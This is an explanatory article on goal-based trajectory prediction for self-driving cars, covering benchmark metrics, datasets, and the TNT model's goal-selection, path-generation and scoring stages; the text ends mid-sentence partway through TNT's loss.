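# Goal-based trajectory prediction for autonomous driving

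## The prediction task and how it is scored

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the task of estimating where the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around a self-driving car will be over the next few seconds. Researchers call each of these road users an agent and the period being predicted, usually 3 to 8 seconds, the horizon. Goal-based models first give a probability to each of many positions where the agent might be at the end of the horizon, keep a few of them, and then generate a path to each. The main alternative, direct regression, outputs whole paths in a single step. The two approaches are compared mostly on a few benchmark scores, which do not all measure the same thing, so a model can do very well on one and poorly on another.

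### Inputs and outputs

Prediction comes between perception and planning. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar data into tracks, which give each agent's position, heading and speed many times a second. Prediction extends those tracks into the future. The planner then uses the forecasts to rule out paths that might end in a collision and to pick a safe one (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*). According to the same survey, Waymo keeps the stages as separate modules that engineers can test one by one, while Tesla forecasts from video with an end-to-end learned model.

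A predictor takes as input the recent positions of every agent in the scene and an HD map, a detailed digital map of the road. The positions are typically sampled ten times per second over the last 1 to 5 seconds. The map released with *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) represents each lane centreline as a polyline, a chain of short straight lines. For each lane segment, it records whether the segment lies in an intersection, whether it has a traffic control, which way it turns, and which segments lead into and out of it. Waymo's map adds lane boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs, speed bumps and the state of the traffic lights.

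The model outputs K trajectories for each agent, each with a confidence. K is usually six, according to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026). A trajectory is a list of future positions. Waymo's benchmark requires 16 positions per trajectory, one every half second for 8 seconds, for up to eight agents per scene. Early competitions scored each agent separately, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026). This is still the usual practice, though newer metrics also score combinations of futures for several agents.

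### Encoding the scene

The context encoder is the network that turns the map and the tracks into features the model can use for prediction. Early encoders drew the scene from above as an image and ran a convolutional network over it, the kind used to recognise objects in photographs. *DenseTNT* (Gu, Sun and Zhao) objects that this loses the structure of the map, and points out that convolutions restrict a model to sampling possible endpoints on a regular grid.

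VectorNet, a 2020 network that many later models adopted, represents lanes and agents' tracks as polylines instead of using an image. It first condenses each polyline into one feature vector. It then applies attention, which combines information from the other vectors using learned weights, so that a car's vector also holds information about its lane and the pedestrian at the kerb. *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) kept the polylines but limited each one's attention to its nearest neighbours. This takes less memory, so the model can process a larger area of map.

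*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) measured how much context improves forecasts by adding it piece by piece to a simple recurrent network on Waymo's data. With only the agents' past second of motion as input, the best of six forecasts for a vehicle was off by 2.63 m on average over 8 seconds. Adding the map as polylines reduced the error to 1.54 m, and adding traffic lights and interactions between agents as well reduced it to 1.34 m. Adding only traffic lights to the map made almost no difference (1.52 m).

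However, a map doesn't help if the model uses it badly. In *Argoverse 2*, Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that a recurrent network predicted worse with map information than without it. A single forecast missed the endpoint 6 seconds ahead by 12.71 m with the map and 8.28 m without. They attribute this to how such simple baselines use the map, which seems right given how well polyline encoders do with similar information.

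### Why a single answer fails

Suppose a car is driving towards a T-junction. Put the car at the origin, heading up the y axis, and say that it is equally likely to end at (−20, 20), having turned left, or at (20, 20), having turned right. Now train a network to output one endpoint, with squared error as the loss. For a forecast of (x, 20) the expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x+20)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(x-20)^2 = x^2+400,$$

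which is smallest at x = 0. The network therefore learns to output (0, 20). That is 20 m wrong whichever way the car turns. It leaves the car in the middle of the junction, where neither turn ends.

Replacing squared error with plain distance doesn't fix the forecast. Every point on the line between the two endpoints then has the same expected error, 20 m, so the loss doesn't favor either turn over the points between them. A network with more capacity would have the same problem. The average of two sensible futures is often not sensible, and T-junctions are only the clearest case. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give an everyday example, a lane marked for both straight-on and left-turning traffic.

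The natural fix is to output several trajectories, one for each mode, where a mode is a distinct way the future could go. But as Gu and colleagues stress, each training example contains only one of many possible futures. A recording can't show the same car turning both left and right from the same moment, so each example provides only one correct trajectory for training the six outputs.

### Winner-takes-all training

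The usual way round this is the winner-takes-all loss, which some papers call variety loss or min-of-K loss. For each example, the training procedure measures the distance from every predicted trajectory to the recorded one, picks the closest, and adjusts only that one:

$$L = \min_{k}\,\lVert \hat{Y}_k - Y\rVert,$$

where Y is the recorded trajectory and Ŷ with subscript k is the k-th prediction. At the T-junction, an output that starts out slightly to the left wins the left-turn examples and drifts towards (−20, 20), while another wins the right turns and drifts towards (20, 20). Both can end up exactly right. Most current models train this way, according to Knoche and colleagues.

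The drawback is that only the closest output learns from each example. The other five get no correction, so an output that is never closest may never learn. Suppose two outputs start at (0, 20) and (100, 100). The first is closer to both the left turn and the right turn (for the right turn, 20 m against 113 m), so it is the only one corrected. The two turns pull it equally in opposite directions, so it stays at (0, 20), the average of the two, and the second output goes unused. Real networks share weights between outputs, so the second output would still move, but the loss would not steer it toward a useful prediction.

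Shi and colleagues describe related problems in direct-regression models. These models converge slowly because they predict all the modes from the same agent feature, and they favour the most frequent behaviours in the training data. Much of the argument for choosing endpoints first is that it could avoid these problems.

Winner-takes-all also trains only positions, so a model needs another loss term to learn how likely each trajectory is. The position loss does not penalize any trajectory except the closest one, even if the others run through a building.

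### Distance scores

The two oldest scores have the same best-of-K logic as the training loss. With T time steps, recorded positions y and predicted positions ŷ, they are

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_{k,t}-y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert \hat{y}_{k,T}-y_T\rVert .$$

The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the mean distance between the recorded path and the best prediction, over all time steps. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) measures the error at the endpoint alone. Benchmarks then average over all scored agents. *Recover to Predict* (2026) uses these formulas, and Waymo's definitions agree with them. For the original Argoverse benchmark, however, Chang and colleagues take the trajectory with the best endpoint and report its average error as minADE, even if another of the six has a lower average. The minADE values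 in two papers can therefore measure slightly different quantities.

Miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the K predictions ends close enough to the true endpoint, which on Argoverse means within 2 m. The score is coarse, but a few very large errors cannot distort it as they can an average distance.

Unlike these three metrics, Brier-minFDE depends on the predicted probabilities. It adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the endpoint error, where p is the probability that the model gave to the trajectory with the nearest endpoint. Suppose the true endpoint is (30, 0) and the nearest of six predictions is (28.5, 0), with probability 0.2. Then minFDE is 1.5 m, the case counts as a hit under a 2 m threshold, and Brier-minFDE is 1.5 + 0.8² = 2.14. If the model had given that trajectory a probability of 0.9, Brier-minFDE would have been 1.51.

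The penalty can never exceed 1, so raising the best trajectory's probability from 0 to 1 improves the score as much as cutting the endpoint error by one metre. Adding a squared probability to a distance in metres is a bit odd, but Wilson and colleagues sort the Argoverse 2 leaderboard by this score. In their December 2022 snapshot, the top entry had a minFDE of 1.36 m and a Brier-minFDE of 1.92, a gap of 0.56. A model would get that gap by giving its best trajectory a probability of 0.25 every time, while splitting the probability equally among six trajectories would give a gap of 0.69. The top entry was therefore only modestly better than chance at identifying the best of its six trajectories. Some of that is an artefact, because predictions that lie close together share the probability of one mode, and the nearest of them gets only part of it.

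A more basic problem with best-of-K scores, which Chang and colleagues raised at the start, is that a model with five good trajectories gets the same error as a model with one good and four bad. They proposed a complementary metric, drivable area compliance, which is the fraction of predicted trajectories that never leave the drivable area. Waymo reports an overlap rate, which measures how often an agent's highest-confidence forecast runs into another object. Neither metric decides the ranking on Waymo or Argoverse 2, so teams competing for a leaderboard place have little reason to improve the four bad trajectories.

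### Waymo's windows and average precision

Waymo also counts misses, but not with a fixed circle. Being 2 m off matters more for a car creeping out of a driveway than for one doing 60 km/h, and being 2 m off sideways can mean the wrong lane. Its test is therefore a rectangle around the true position, lined up with the agent's direction of travel. The base limits, as Ettinger and colleagues set them, are these:

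| Time ahead | Limit along the road | Limit across the road |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2 m | 1 m |
| 5 s | 3.6 m | 1.8 m |
| 8 s | 6 m | 3 m |

The limits then scale with the agent's starting speed. They apply in full above 11 m/s, are halved below 1.4 m/s, and change linearly in between. For example, an error of 1.5 m along the road at 3 seconds is a hit for a fast car but a miss for a very slow one, whose limit is 1 m.

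Waymo uses this window to compute mean average precision (mAP), a score that comes from object detection. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page gives the official definition. The procedure first sorts agents into eight buckets by what they actually did: standing still, going straight, and left and right versions of bearing slightly to one side, turning, and making a U-turn. Within each bucket, it pools the predictions for all agents and ranks them by confidence. A prediction inside its agent's window is a true positive, but each agent can have only one, so only the most confident hit counts. All other predictions are false positives. Going down the ranked list gives a curve of precision (the share of predictions so far that are true positives) against recall (the share of agents found so far), and the area under this curve is the average precision. mAP is the mean over the eight buckets, so rare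 U-turns count as much as driving straight.

Soft mAP differs from mAP only in that it ignores a second prediction that falls inside an agent's window, which mAP counts as a false positive. For example, a bucket might have two agents, A and B, and three predictions at the top of the list: a hit on A with confidence 0.6, another hit on A with 0.5, and a hit on B with 0.4. Under mAP, precision is 1 after the first hit on A and two thirds after the hit on B, so the average precision is 0.83. Soft mAP ignores the second hit on A, so the score is 1. Waymo ranks entries by soft mAP, averaged over 3, 5 and 8 seconds and over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, with miss rate as the secondary measure. The confidences need not sum to 1, since only their order affects the score.

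This makes mAP much harder to inflate with extra predictions. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the number of predictions their baseline made per agent, minADE kept improving. But mAP peaked at three predictions for the 3- and 5-second horizons and at six for the 8-second horizon, because further predictions added confident mistakes along with the occasional hit.

The two kinds of score also reward different predictions. Suppose a car will almost certainly go straight but its speed is uncertain. To lower minFDE, a model should space most of its six predictions a few metres apart along the straight lane, so that one ends very close to the car's actual final position. For soft mAP, one prediction per window is enough, and the others are better used to cover the turns. Knoche and colleagues found the clearest example of this conflict in DONUT, a leading model on Argoverse 2, whose soft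 mAP on Waymo was "extremely poor" when they trained it with its original distance-based loss. They argue that models should first learn a good probability distribution, then choose the six trajectories separately for each metric. A version of DONUT that they rebuilt this way reached state-of-the-art results on all of Waymo's metrics, which suggests that leaderboard results depend a fair amount on tuning to the score.

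### The datasets

Five public datasets carry most of the research.

| Dataset | Size | History | Horizon | Samples per second | Agents scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 323,557 sequences | 2 s | 3 s | 10 | vehicles |
| Argoverse 2 | 250,000 scenarios | 5 s | 6 s | 10 | five types, including buses and motorcycles |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | 103,354 segments of 20 s | 1 s | 8 s | 10 | vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists |
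| INTERACTION | 16.5 hours, about 40,000 tracks | not fixed | 3 s | 10 | one type |
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes, 5.5 hours | 2 s | 6 s | 2 | vehicles |

For Argoverse 1, Chang and colleagues give a total of 324,557 in their text, but their training, validation and test sets add up to 323,557. The Waymo count comes from Waymo's *Motion* page. Waymo cuts each segment into overlapping 9-second windows, so there are more training examples than segments. INTERACTION consists of drone footage of chosen locations such as roundabouts. Ettinger and colleagues list it as one continuous body of recordings, not divided into segments, so it has no set history length.

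These datasets are deliberately harder than ordinary driving. Most cars are parked or moving at a steady speed, so a model could score well on unfiltered data by assuming that they will continue as they are. For Argoverse 1, Chang and colleagues searched 1,006 hours of driving and kept the 320 in which vehicles did something interesting, such as turning, changing lanes or crossing an intersection. Wilson and colleagues made Argoverse 2 harder still, partly because scores on Argoverse 1 had begun to level off. A constant-velocity forecast misses the endpoint by 7.89 m on Argoverse 1 and by 17.44 m on Argoverse 2, but much of the difference comes from the doubled horizon, so raw errors from different datasets are not directly comparable.

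The benchmarks are easier than real driving in one respect. Waymo produced its tracks offline, with software that had no time limit and could use each agent's future as well as its past. A car in traffic has to work from rougher tracks.

Four of the five are still in use in 2026. Knoche and colleagues treat Argoverse 2 and Waymo as the most popular benchmarks. Waymo is holding no formal contests this year, but its leaderboards "remain fully active", according to its *Challenges* page. Argoverse 1 is still used alongside its successor. *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026), from August, reports results on both versions. The evidence for nuScenes is weaker. It consists of a March 2026 entry for the model in *SHARP* (2026) on Wizwand's *Motion Forecasting on nuScenes (test)*, a page that collects published results. It is unclear how much current work still uses INTERACTION.

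## What a goal is and why it is predicted first

A goal is an agent's position at the end of the prediction horizon. In a 3-second forecast, a car's goal is where it will be in 3 seconds, not the destination of its trip. Some papers call the goal a target or an endpoint. Goal-based models predict the goal first because their designers expect the rest of the path to be easy to predict once the model has the endpoint.

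### Splitting the forecast in two

Let x be the scene (the map and every agent's past motion), s the agent's future trajectory, and G a set of possible goals. Goal-based models write the probability of a trajectory as

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_{g \in G} p(g \mid x)\; p(s \mid g, x).$$

Here p(g | x) is the probability that the agent ends at g, and p(s | g, x) is the probability that it takes path s if it ends there. Suppose a car is nearing a T-junction, and a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a goal on the left arm, 0.3 to one on the right arm and 0.1 to one at the stop line. If a path to the left-hand goal has a 0.2 probability of crossing a cycle lane, and no path to the other goals crosses it, the probability that the car enters the cycle lane is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

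*TNT* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts from an integral over all plausible positions and replaces it with this sum over discrete ones. *Trajectory Prediction with Graph-based Dual-scale Context Fusion* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses an approximation sign in the same formula because real endpoints rarely fall exactly on a candidate. Apart from that rounding, the formula follows from the rules of probability and would hold for any kind of traffic. It becomes a claim about driving only when a model uses a small G and a simple form for p(s | g, x).

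The usual interpretation of the formula comes from *MultiPath*, an earlier Waymo model (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019). *MultiPath* separates intent uncertainty, about what an agent is trying to do (such as which lane it wants to reach), from control uncertainty, about the exact sequence of positions it will follow to get there. Zhao and colleagues kept this distinction, using the goal probabilities to represent intent and the path to represent control. The correspondence is only approximate, because differences in speed also change the goal.

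Predicting a goal first also turns the hard part of the problem into classification. Take the earlier T-junction, where the car is equally likely to turn left or right. Give the network three candidates, the two turns and the useless average between them, and train it to put a probability on each. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the expected loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{left}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{right}},$$

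which is smallest when both turns get probability ½ and the middle gets nothing. Unlike with a winner-takes-all loss, every example also trains every candidate, because the probabilities sum to 1 and raising one lowers the others.

Chai and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on an artificial junction where cars took the left, middle and right paths with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Their model, which used three fixed template paths, learned the right probabilities. A winner-takes-all network with five free outputs collapsed to one or two useful paths across five trials and four learning rates. The test favored the templates, since the data followed the model's own assumptions and the three templates matched the junction's three paths. Still, it clearly demonstrates the failure that goal-based models are meant to avoid.

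### Three premises

The case for goals rests on three premises about how agents move:

1. The endpoint carries most of the uncertainty about the future.
2. Given the endpoint, one path is much more likely than the rest.
3. A finite set of candidates can cover the endpoints.

Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the uncertainty is in the endpoint. They say that an agent's intention is the main unknown, and that a model can generate the trajectory "with high accuracy" once it has the endpoint. Giving a model the true endpoint would refute this if its errors along the way hardly shrank.

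Knowing the endpoint could remove nearly all of the error in metres and still leave two distinct routes, such as one on each side of a puddle. Zhao and colleagues call the assumption that one path dominates "strong but reasonable" and consider it certainly true for short horizons. For longer ones, they suggest predicting intermediate targets as well. The assumption would fail if agents in similar situations often reached the same endpoint by clearly different paths, or followed the same path with clearly different timing. In 8 seconds, one driver can wait for a gap and then hurry while another rolls forward steadily, and both may finish in the same place. This is much harder to do in 3 seconds.

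The premise about finite coverage is trivially true if the set can be any size. At 50 km/h a car covers 42 m in 3 seconds, so a grid with one candidate per square metre, out to 42 m in every direction, needs about 5,500 candidates. For 8 seconds, a grid with the same spacing needs about 39,000. Most of those points are behind the car or inside buildings, so the premise is useful in practice only if a set small enough to score quickly can cover the rest.

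In *CoverNet*, Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues (2019) took 20,000 recorded vehicle trajectories and searched for a smaller set, so that each recorded trajectory stayed within a chosen distance of at least one in the set throughout. For 6-second trajectories and a distance of 2 m, fewer than 2,000 were enough. Because this limit also applies at the final moment, every recorded endpoint is within 2 m of an endpoint in the smaller set.

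Evidence against finite coverage would be a substantial share of real endpoints lying further from every candidate than the application can tolerate. The risk is greater for candidate sets built from the map. Zhao and colleagues place vehicle candidates along lanes because they assume that vehicles never stray far from them. Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out that human drivers turn from the wrong lane and change lanes across solid lines. A turn from the wrong lane may still end near a candidate in an ordinary lane, but a model that considers only lanes the car can legally reach would leave that candidate out. Experiments with TNT, the first complete model of this kind for cars, test all three premises to some extent.

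### What a goal is not

Several other methods also predict something coarse before the path, and the literature uses "intent" for most of them.

A manoeuvre class is a label such as "turn left". It doesn't fix a position, since a car that turns left may be 10 m or 40 m past the junction when the prediction horizon ends. *IntentNet* (Casas, Luo and Urtasun, 2021; first presented in 2018) sorts vehicles into eight classes: keeping lane, turning left or right, changing lane to the left or right, stopping or stopped, parked, and other. It feeds the class probabilities into the layers that predict motion, but outputs only one trajectory per detected vehicle, so a car that is equally likely to turn left or right could get a path down the middle. Zhao and colleagues object that people must define such classes by hand for each task, and that one class may contain several different futures.

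Anchor trajectories are whole template paths. In MultiPath, k-means clustering groups recorded trajectories, and the average of each cluster becomes an anchor. The network gives each anchor a probability and then shifts its positions to suit the road. CoverNet classifies over a much larger set of paths and does not shift them. MultiPath's formula is the same as the one above, with anchors in place of goals. The main difference is that an anchor takes many more numbers to describe. A 6-second path at ten positions per second takes 120, while a goal takes two, and Zhao and colleagues argue that models can estimate goals more reliably for this reason.

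Goals are also easier than anchors to fit to a particular road. MultiPath has to consider many fixed anchors in each scene and discard nearly all of them as unsuitable. *MultiPath++* (2021) therefore replaced them with anchors that the network learns during training. Phan-Minh and colleagues instead generated paths from the vehicle's current speed with a simple model of steering and acceleration. One advantage of anchors over goals, however, is that two anchors can reach the same place by different routes.

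A latent variable is a vector of random numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. The standard example is the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which draws a random vector, combines it with features of the scene, and decodes the result into a trajectory. Different draws give different futures. But no particular number in the vector stands for "left", so estimating the probability of a left turn requires drawing many samples and counting the left turns. Chai and colleagues ask how many samples are needed to estimate the chance that a pedestrian will jaywalk. If the true chance is 1 in 100, 20 draws will include no jaywalking 82% of the time, and 100 draws will include none 37% of the time. They also object to a safety-critical system whose output varies between runs.

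A goal lane is the lane an agent will follow. It has a direction but no stopping point, so it doesn't specify how far the agent will travel. Dividing the lane into short segments only partly fixes this. Zhang and colleagues note that different behaviours can end in the same segment, especially at low speed.

Most people would understand a driver's goal to be the destination of the journey. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred destinations and routes from the part of a trip that a driver had already completed. The destination may be many kilometres away, and knowing it helps predict the next few seconds only to the extent that it determines the next turn.

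### Three awkward cases

The definition produces some odd results, and they are useful for seeing what a goal probability means.

A car may still be in the middle of a junction when the forecast horizon ends. If it is 5 m into a left turn with a radius of 10 m, it is only about 1.2 m from where it would be had it driven 5 m straight on. The two futures have nearly the same goal, and under Argoverse's 2 m threshold one prediction would count as a hit for both. A 3-second forecast may therefore be correct without showing whether the car is turning. With an 8-second horizon, the same car would probably be well past the junction, and its possible goals would be far apart. The number of distinct goals therefore depends on when the forecast ends, even if the driver decided whether to turn long before then.

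Suppose two drivers both intend to go straight on in the same lane, one at 10 m/s and the other at 14 m/s. After 3 seconds their goals are 12 m apart. The drivers share a manoeuvre class, a goal lane and perhaps a destination, but they have different goals, so it is misleading to equate the goal with intent. On an ordinary road, much of the goal distribution is spread along one lane because the driver's speed is uncertain. This is an advantage for the formula, since any uncertainty included in the goal no longer has to be in the path.

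A parked car also has a goal, its present position, though it may not have a driver. In the data that Casas and colleagues collected from North American cities, 29.1 million of about 54.3 million labelled examples were parked vehicles. The forecast is easy if the car stays parked and the candidate goals include a point near the kerb as well as points along the lane. But a car waiting at a red light also has its present position as its goal if the light doesn't change before the forecast period ends. The single most likely goal therefore doesn't distinguish the waiting car from the parked one, although IntentNet's classes do. The difference appears only in the rest of the goal distribution, where the waiting car should have substantial probability on goals beyond the light.

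### From planning to endpoints

The idea of inferring a destination before predicting a path came from research on pedestrians. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) assumes that people move efficiently towards their intended destinations. It models walking as a Markov decision process in which each step has a penalty that depends on the surroundings. The method learns these penalties from recorded walks and gives every route a probability, which is higher for routes with lower total penalties. Because the penalties depend on features of the environment and not on particular places, the method still works after someone moves the furniture, or in a different building.

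This work predicted walks towards places that the researchers could list beforehand. A car can't list them, because it sees each street for the first time when it has to predict. *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction* (Rehder and Kloeden, 2015) therefore replaced the list with a short-term destination, the pedestrian's position at a fixed future time T. This is essentially the modern definition of a goal.

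Their method begins with possible goals spread evenly around the pedestrian. For each goal it spreads probability over a grid forwards in time from the pedestrian's present state, and backwards in time from the goal. Multiplying the two grids gives the pedestrian's likely state at every moment in between:

$$p(X_t \mid X_0, X_T) \propto \Phi_t^{+}\,\Phi_t^{-},$$

where X₀ is the starting state, X_T the goal, and Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ the forward and backward grids. When a new measurement arrives, the method checks how well each goal had predicted it, raises the weight of the goals that did well, and replaces unlikely goals with new ones elsewhere. Eight goals were enough for their experiments.

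Rehder and Kloeden compared their goal-based forecasts with a Kalman filter that assumed constant velocity. The filter was slightly better over the first second, but the goal-based forecasts were clearly better beyond 1.5 seconds. When they supplied the true goal, adding information about kerbs, obstacles or the road made little difference, because the goal had a much larger influence. With inferred goals, accuracy fell off after about two seconds, as the pedestrian came close to the goal and small errors in the inferred goal's position began to matter. Both findings fit the premise that the endpoint is the hard part to predict. One of their simulations fits the other premises less well, because a pedestrian with a fixed start and goal had several likely positions halfway when four obstacles were in the way.

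Mangalam, Girase and colleagues (2020), in *It is not the Journey but the Destination*, brought the idea to deep-learning benchmarks with PECNet, a pedestrian model. They treat a walk as a series of sub-goals on the way to a long-term destination, and predict only the sub-goal at the end of the horizon. PECNet generates this endpoint using a random latent vector z. During training, one small network encodes the pedestrian's past positions and another encodes the true endpoint. From these encodings, the model computes the mean and spread of a normal distribution, samples z from it, and reconstructs the endpoint from z and the encoded past. The loss penalises errors in the endpoint and along the path, and keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal.

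After training there is no true endpoint to encode, so PECNet draws z from a normal distribution centred on zero, and each draw gives one endpoint. The model then combines each pedestrian's past path and sampled endpoint with those of the people nearby, and fills in the positions leading to the endpoint. Mangalam and colleagues widen the distribution when the model is allowed twenty predictions. When it is allowed only a few, they cut off the distribution's extremes so that each prediction is less likely to be an unusual endpoint.

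On the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows a university campus from above, the best of PECNet's twenty predictions had an average error of 9.96 pixels and a final error of 15.88 over 4.8 seconds. The previous best results were 12.60 and 22.30. On ETH/UCY, a set of five pedestrian scenes, PECNet reduced the average error from 0.49 m to 0.29 m and the final error from 0.97 m to 0.48 m. Without the adjusted draws and the interaction between pedestrians, its errors on the drone data were 10.56 and 16.72 pixels, so most of the gain remained. This suggests that much of the gain came from the endpoints, although the older models differed from PECNet in other ways too.

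A more direct test gave PECNet the true endpoint, which reduced its average error to 8.24 pixels, compared with 17.29 when it had to predict the endpoint with a single guess. The endpoint therefore accounted for roughly half of the error on this dataset, less than the premise suggests. Some of the remaining error may come from the simple path network rather than real uncertainty about the route. Mangalam and colleagues also trained versions that predicted an earlier position first. The error in that position increased until about the seventh of the twelve future steps, then levelled off and fell slightly. They take this as a sign that pedestrians steer towards a destination, which makes their final position easier to predict than their position halfway.

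PECNet's endpoints are explicit positions, but they have no probabilities attached because each is one random draw. To estimate how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road, a planner would still have to draw many endpoints and count how many fall in the road.

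## A complete two-stage model: TNT

TNT (target-driven trajectory prediction) assigns each candidate goal an explicit probability, so a planner doesn't have to estimate probabilities from random samples. Zhao and colleagues, at Waymo and Google Research, presented it at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning. The model has two main stages: it chooses goals, then generates a path to each. A further scoring step, which Zhao and colleagues count as a third stage, selects a short list of paths. For a typical vehicle, TNT starts with about 1,000 candidate goals, keeps 50, generates a path to each and outputs six of those paths.

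### From the scene to 50 goals

TNT encodes the scene with *VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which splits each polyline into short vectors. Each vector contains its start and end points, attributes such as a speed limit or a timestamp, and its polyline's number. A small network processes all the vectors in a polyline, takes the largest value of each feature across them, and attaches the result to every vector. After several rounds, taking the maximum once more gives a single feature vector per polyline for the attention step. All coordinates are relative to the agent's last observed position.

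Attention then produces one feature vector, x, for the agent. TNT scores each goal candidate using only x and the candidate's two coordinates, so x has to contain everything relevant about the road near all 1,000 candidates.

On Argoverse, TNT places vehicle candidates along lane centrelines, with at least one every metre. On INTERACTION, it uses lane boundaries instead. Pedestrians move more freely, so their candidates form a square grid around them. For one pedestrian dataset, Zhao and colleagues used a 20 m by 20 m grid with half-metre cells, which gives 1,600 candidates. The figure of 1,000 vehicle candidates is only an example. In *A Survey on Deep-Learning Approaches for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2021) rebuilt TNT and let the number of candidates vary from scene to scene, because a fixed number can leave out places that a fast car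 could reach.

A network with two layers gives each candidate g a score f(g, x), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$\pi_n = \frac{\exp f(g_n, x)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp f(g_m, x)}.$$

A similar network predicts an offset (ν_x, ν_y) for each candidate, which is a small shift away from its position on the map. This allows for cars that drive slightly to one side of the centreline, for example. The loss for this stage is

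$$L_1 = -\log \pi_u + H(\nu_x^u - \Delta x^u) + H(\nu_y^u - \Delta y^u),$$

where u is the candidate nearest the true endpoint and (Δx, Δy) is the shift that would move it onto that endpoint. H is the Huber loss, which is half the squared error when the error is small and grows only linearly when it is large, so a few badly wrong examples don't dominate the training.

Suppose a car ends at (0.6, 27.3) and the nearest candidate is at (0, 27). The correct offset is (0.6, 0.3). If the model gives this candidate a probability of 0.05 and an offset of (0.4, 0.1), the classification term is −log 0.05 = 3.00 and each Huber term is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, so nearly all of the loss comes from the classification term.

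The classification term ignores distance, so it penalises probability placed on a candidate one metre too far along the lane as much as probability placed on one around the corner. Cars in similar situations also stop at slightly different points, so a well-trained model spreads the probability of a single manoeuvre over many neighbouring candidates. This causes problems later, when the model has to select only six.

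TNT keeps the 50 most probable candidates and shifts each by its offset. Keeping more would lower the chance of dropping the right goal, but the model would then have to generate and score more paths.

### One path per goal

The path network also has two layers. It takes x and one goal, and outputs every future position at once, which on Argoverse means 30 positions over 3 seconds. Its loss adds up the errors over all T time steps:

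$$L_2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\hat{s}_t - s_t),$$

where s is the recorded position, ŝ is the predicted one, and H applies to each coordinate. In terms of probability, this stage assumes

$$p(s \mid g, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid g, x),$$

with a single peak for each position. The product means that the positions are independent of one another once the goal and the scene are fixed, which is why the network can output them together without working forward one step at a time. The single peak is the premise that one path to a goal is much more likely than the others.

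Training this network on goals the model picks would teach it to ignore them if enough of those goals were wrong. For example, early in training, the model might pick a goal on the right when the recorded car turned left. The loss would then compare a path to the right-hand goal with the recorded left turn, penalizing the network for following its goal.

TNT avoids this by giving the path network the true endpoint during training and predicted goals only afterwards. This technique is called teacher forcing, a term that comes from recurrent networks, which generate a sequence one item at a time. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) describes it as feeding the network observed values during training and its own predictions when it generates a sequence. DenseTNT, by Gu and colleagues, also uses teacher forcing.

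The drawback is that the network's inputs in use differ from its inputs in training. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) studied this problem in networks that write sentences. An early wrong word can put such a network in a situation it never met in training and lead to more errors. As training went on, the researchers replaced more and more of the true words with the network's own. On image captions, this raised BLEU-4, which measures overlap with captions written by people, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only the network's own words from the start lowered it to 11.2.

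This should affect TNT less, because its path network never takes its own output as input, so errors can't build up from step to step. However, in training the network only gets goals that a real driver reached in that scene. Many of the 50 predicted goals are points the driver didn't reach, such as one 45 m ahead of a car that has slowed to walking pace. The path loss doesn't determine what the network should output for a goal like that.

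*NavWM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a recent robot navigation model, keeps much of TNT's design, including the offsets, the Huber losses and the independent time steps, but trains the path network differently. It gives the network the model's own shifted goals and applies the loss only to the path whose goal matches the true endpoint. This exposes the network to small errors in the goals without training it on goals that contradict the true path.

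### Scoring whole trajectories

TNT scores the trajectories again, rather than simply outputting the paths to its most probable goals, because a goal can look likely when the path to it does not. Take a car approaching a tight corner at 12 m/s. A goal just past the corner may have a high probability because many cars go that way, but reaching it in 3 seconds might mean taking the corner faster than anyone does. The scoring stage can use the speed and curvature of the whole path, which aren't available when the goal stage scores positions.

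It gives each of the M = 50 trajectories a score h(s, x) and applies another softmax:

$$\phi_m = \frac{\exp h(s^m, x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp h(s^j, x)}.$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this stage as taking all the other predicted trajectories into account, but in the formula the others appear only in the denominator. The function h takes one trajectory at a time, so it can't lower a trajectory's score for being a near copy of another.

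The training labels ψ depend on how close each trajectory is to the recorded one:

$$\psi_m = \frac{\exp(-D_m/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(-D_j/\alpha)}, \qquad L_3 = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \psi_m \log \phi_m .$$

D is the largest squared distance between the two trajectories at any time step, and α is a constant that sets how sharply the labels favour the closest trajectory. With α = 0.01, the closest trajectory usually gets a far larger label than any other. For example, if the largest errors of the best two trajectories are 0.5 m and 0.6 m, their values of D are 0.25 and 0.36, and the better one gets a label about 60,000 times as large. The second gets a noticeable label only if the two largest errors are within a few centimetres of each other. In practice, the scoring stage therefore learns to pick out the single closest trajectory of the 50.

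The total loss is

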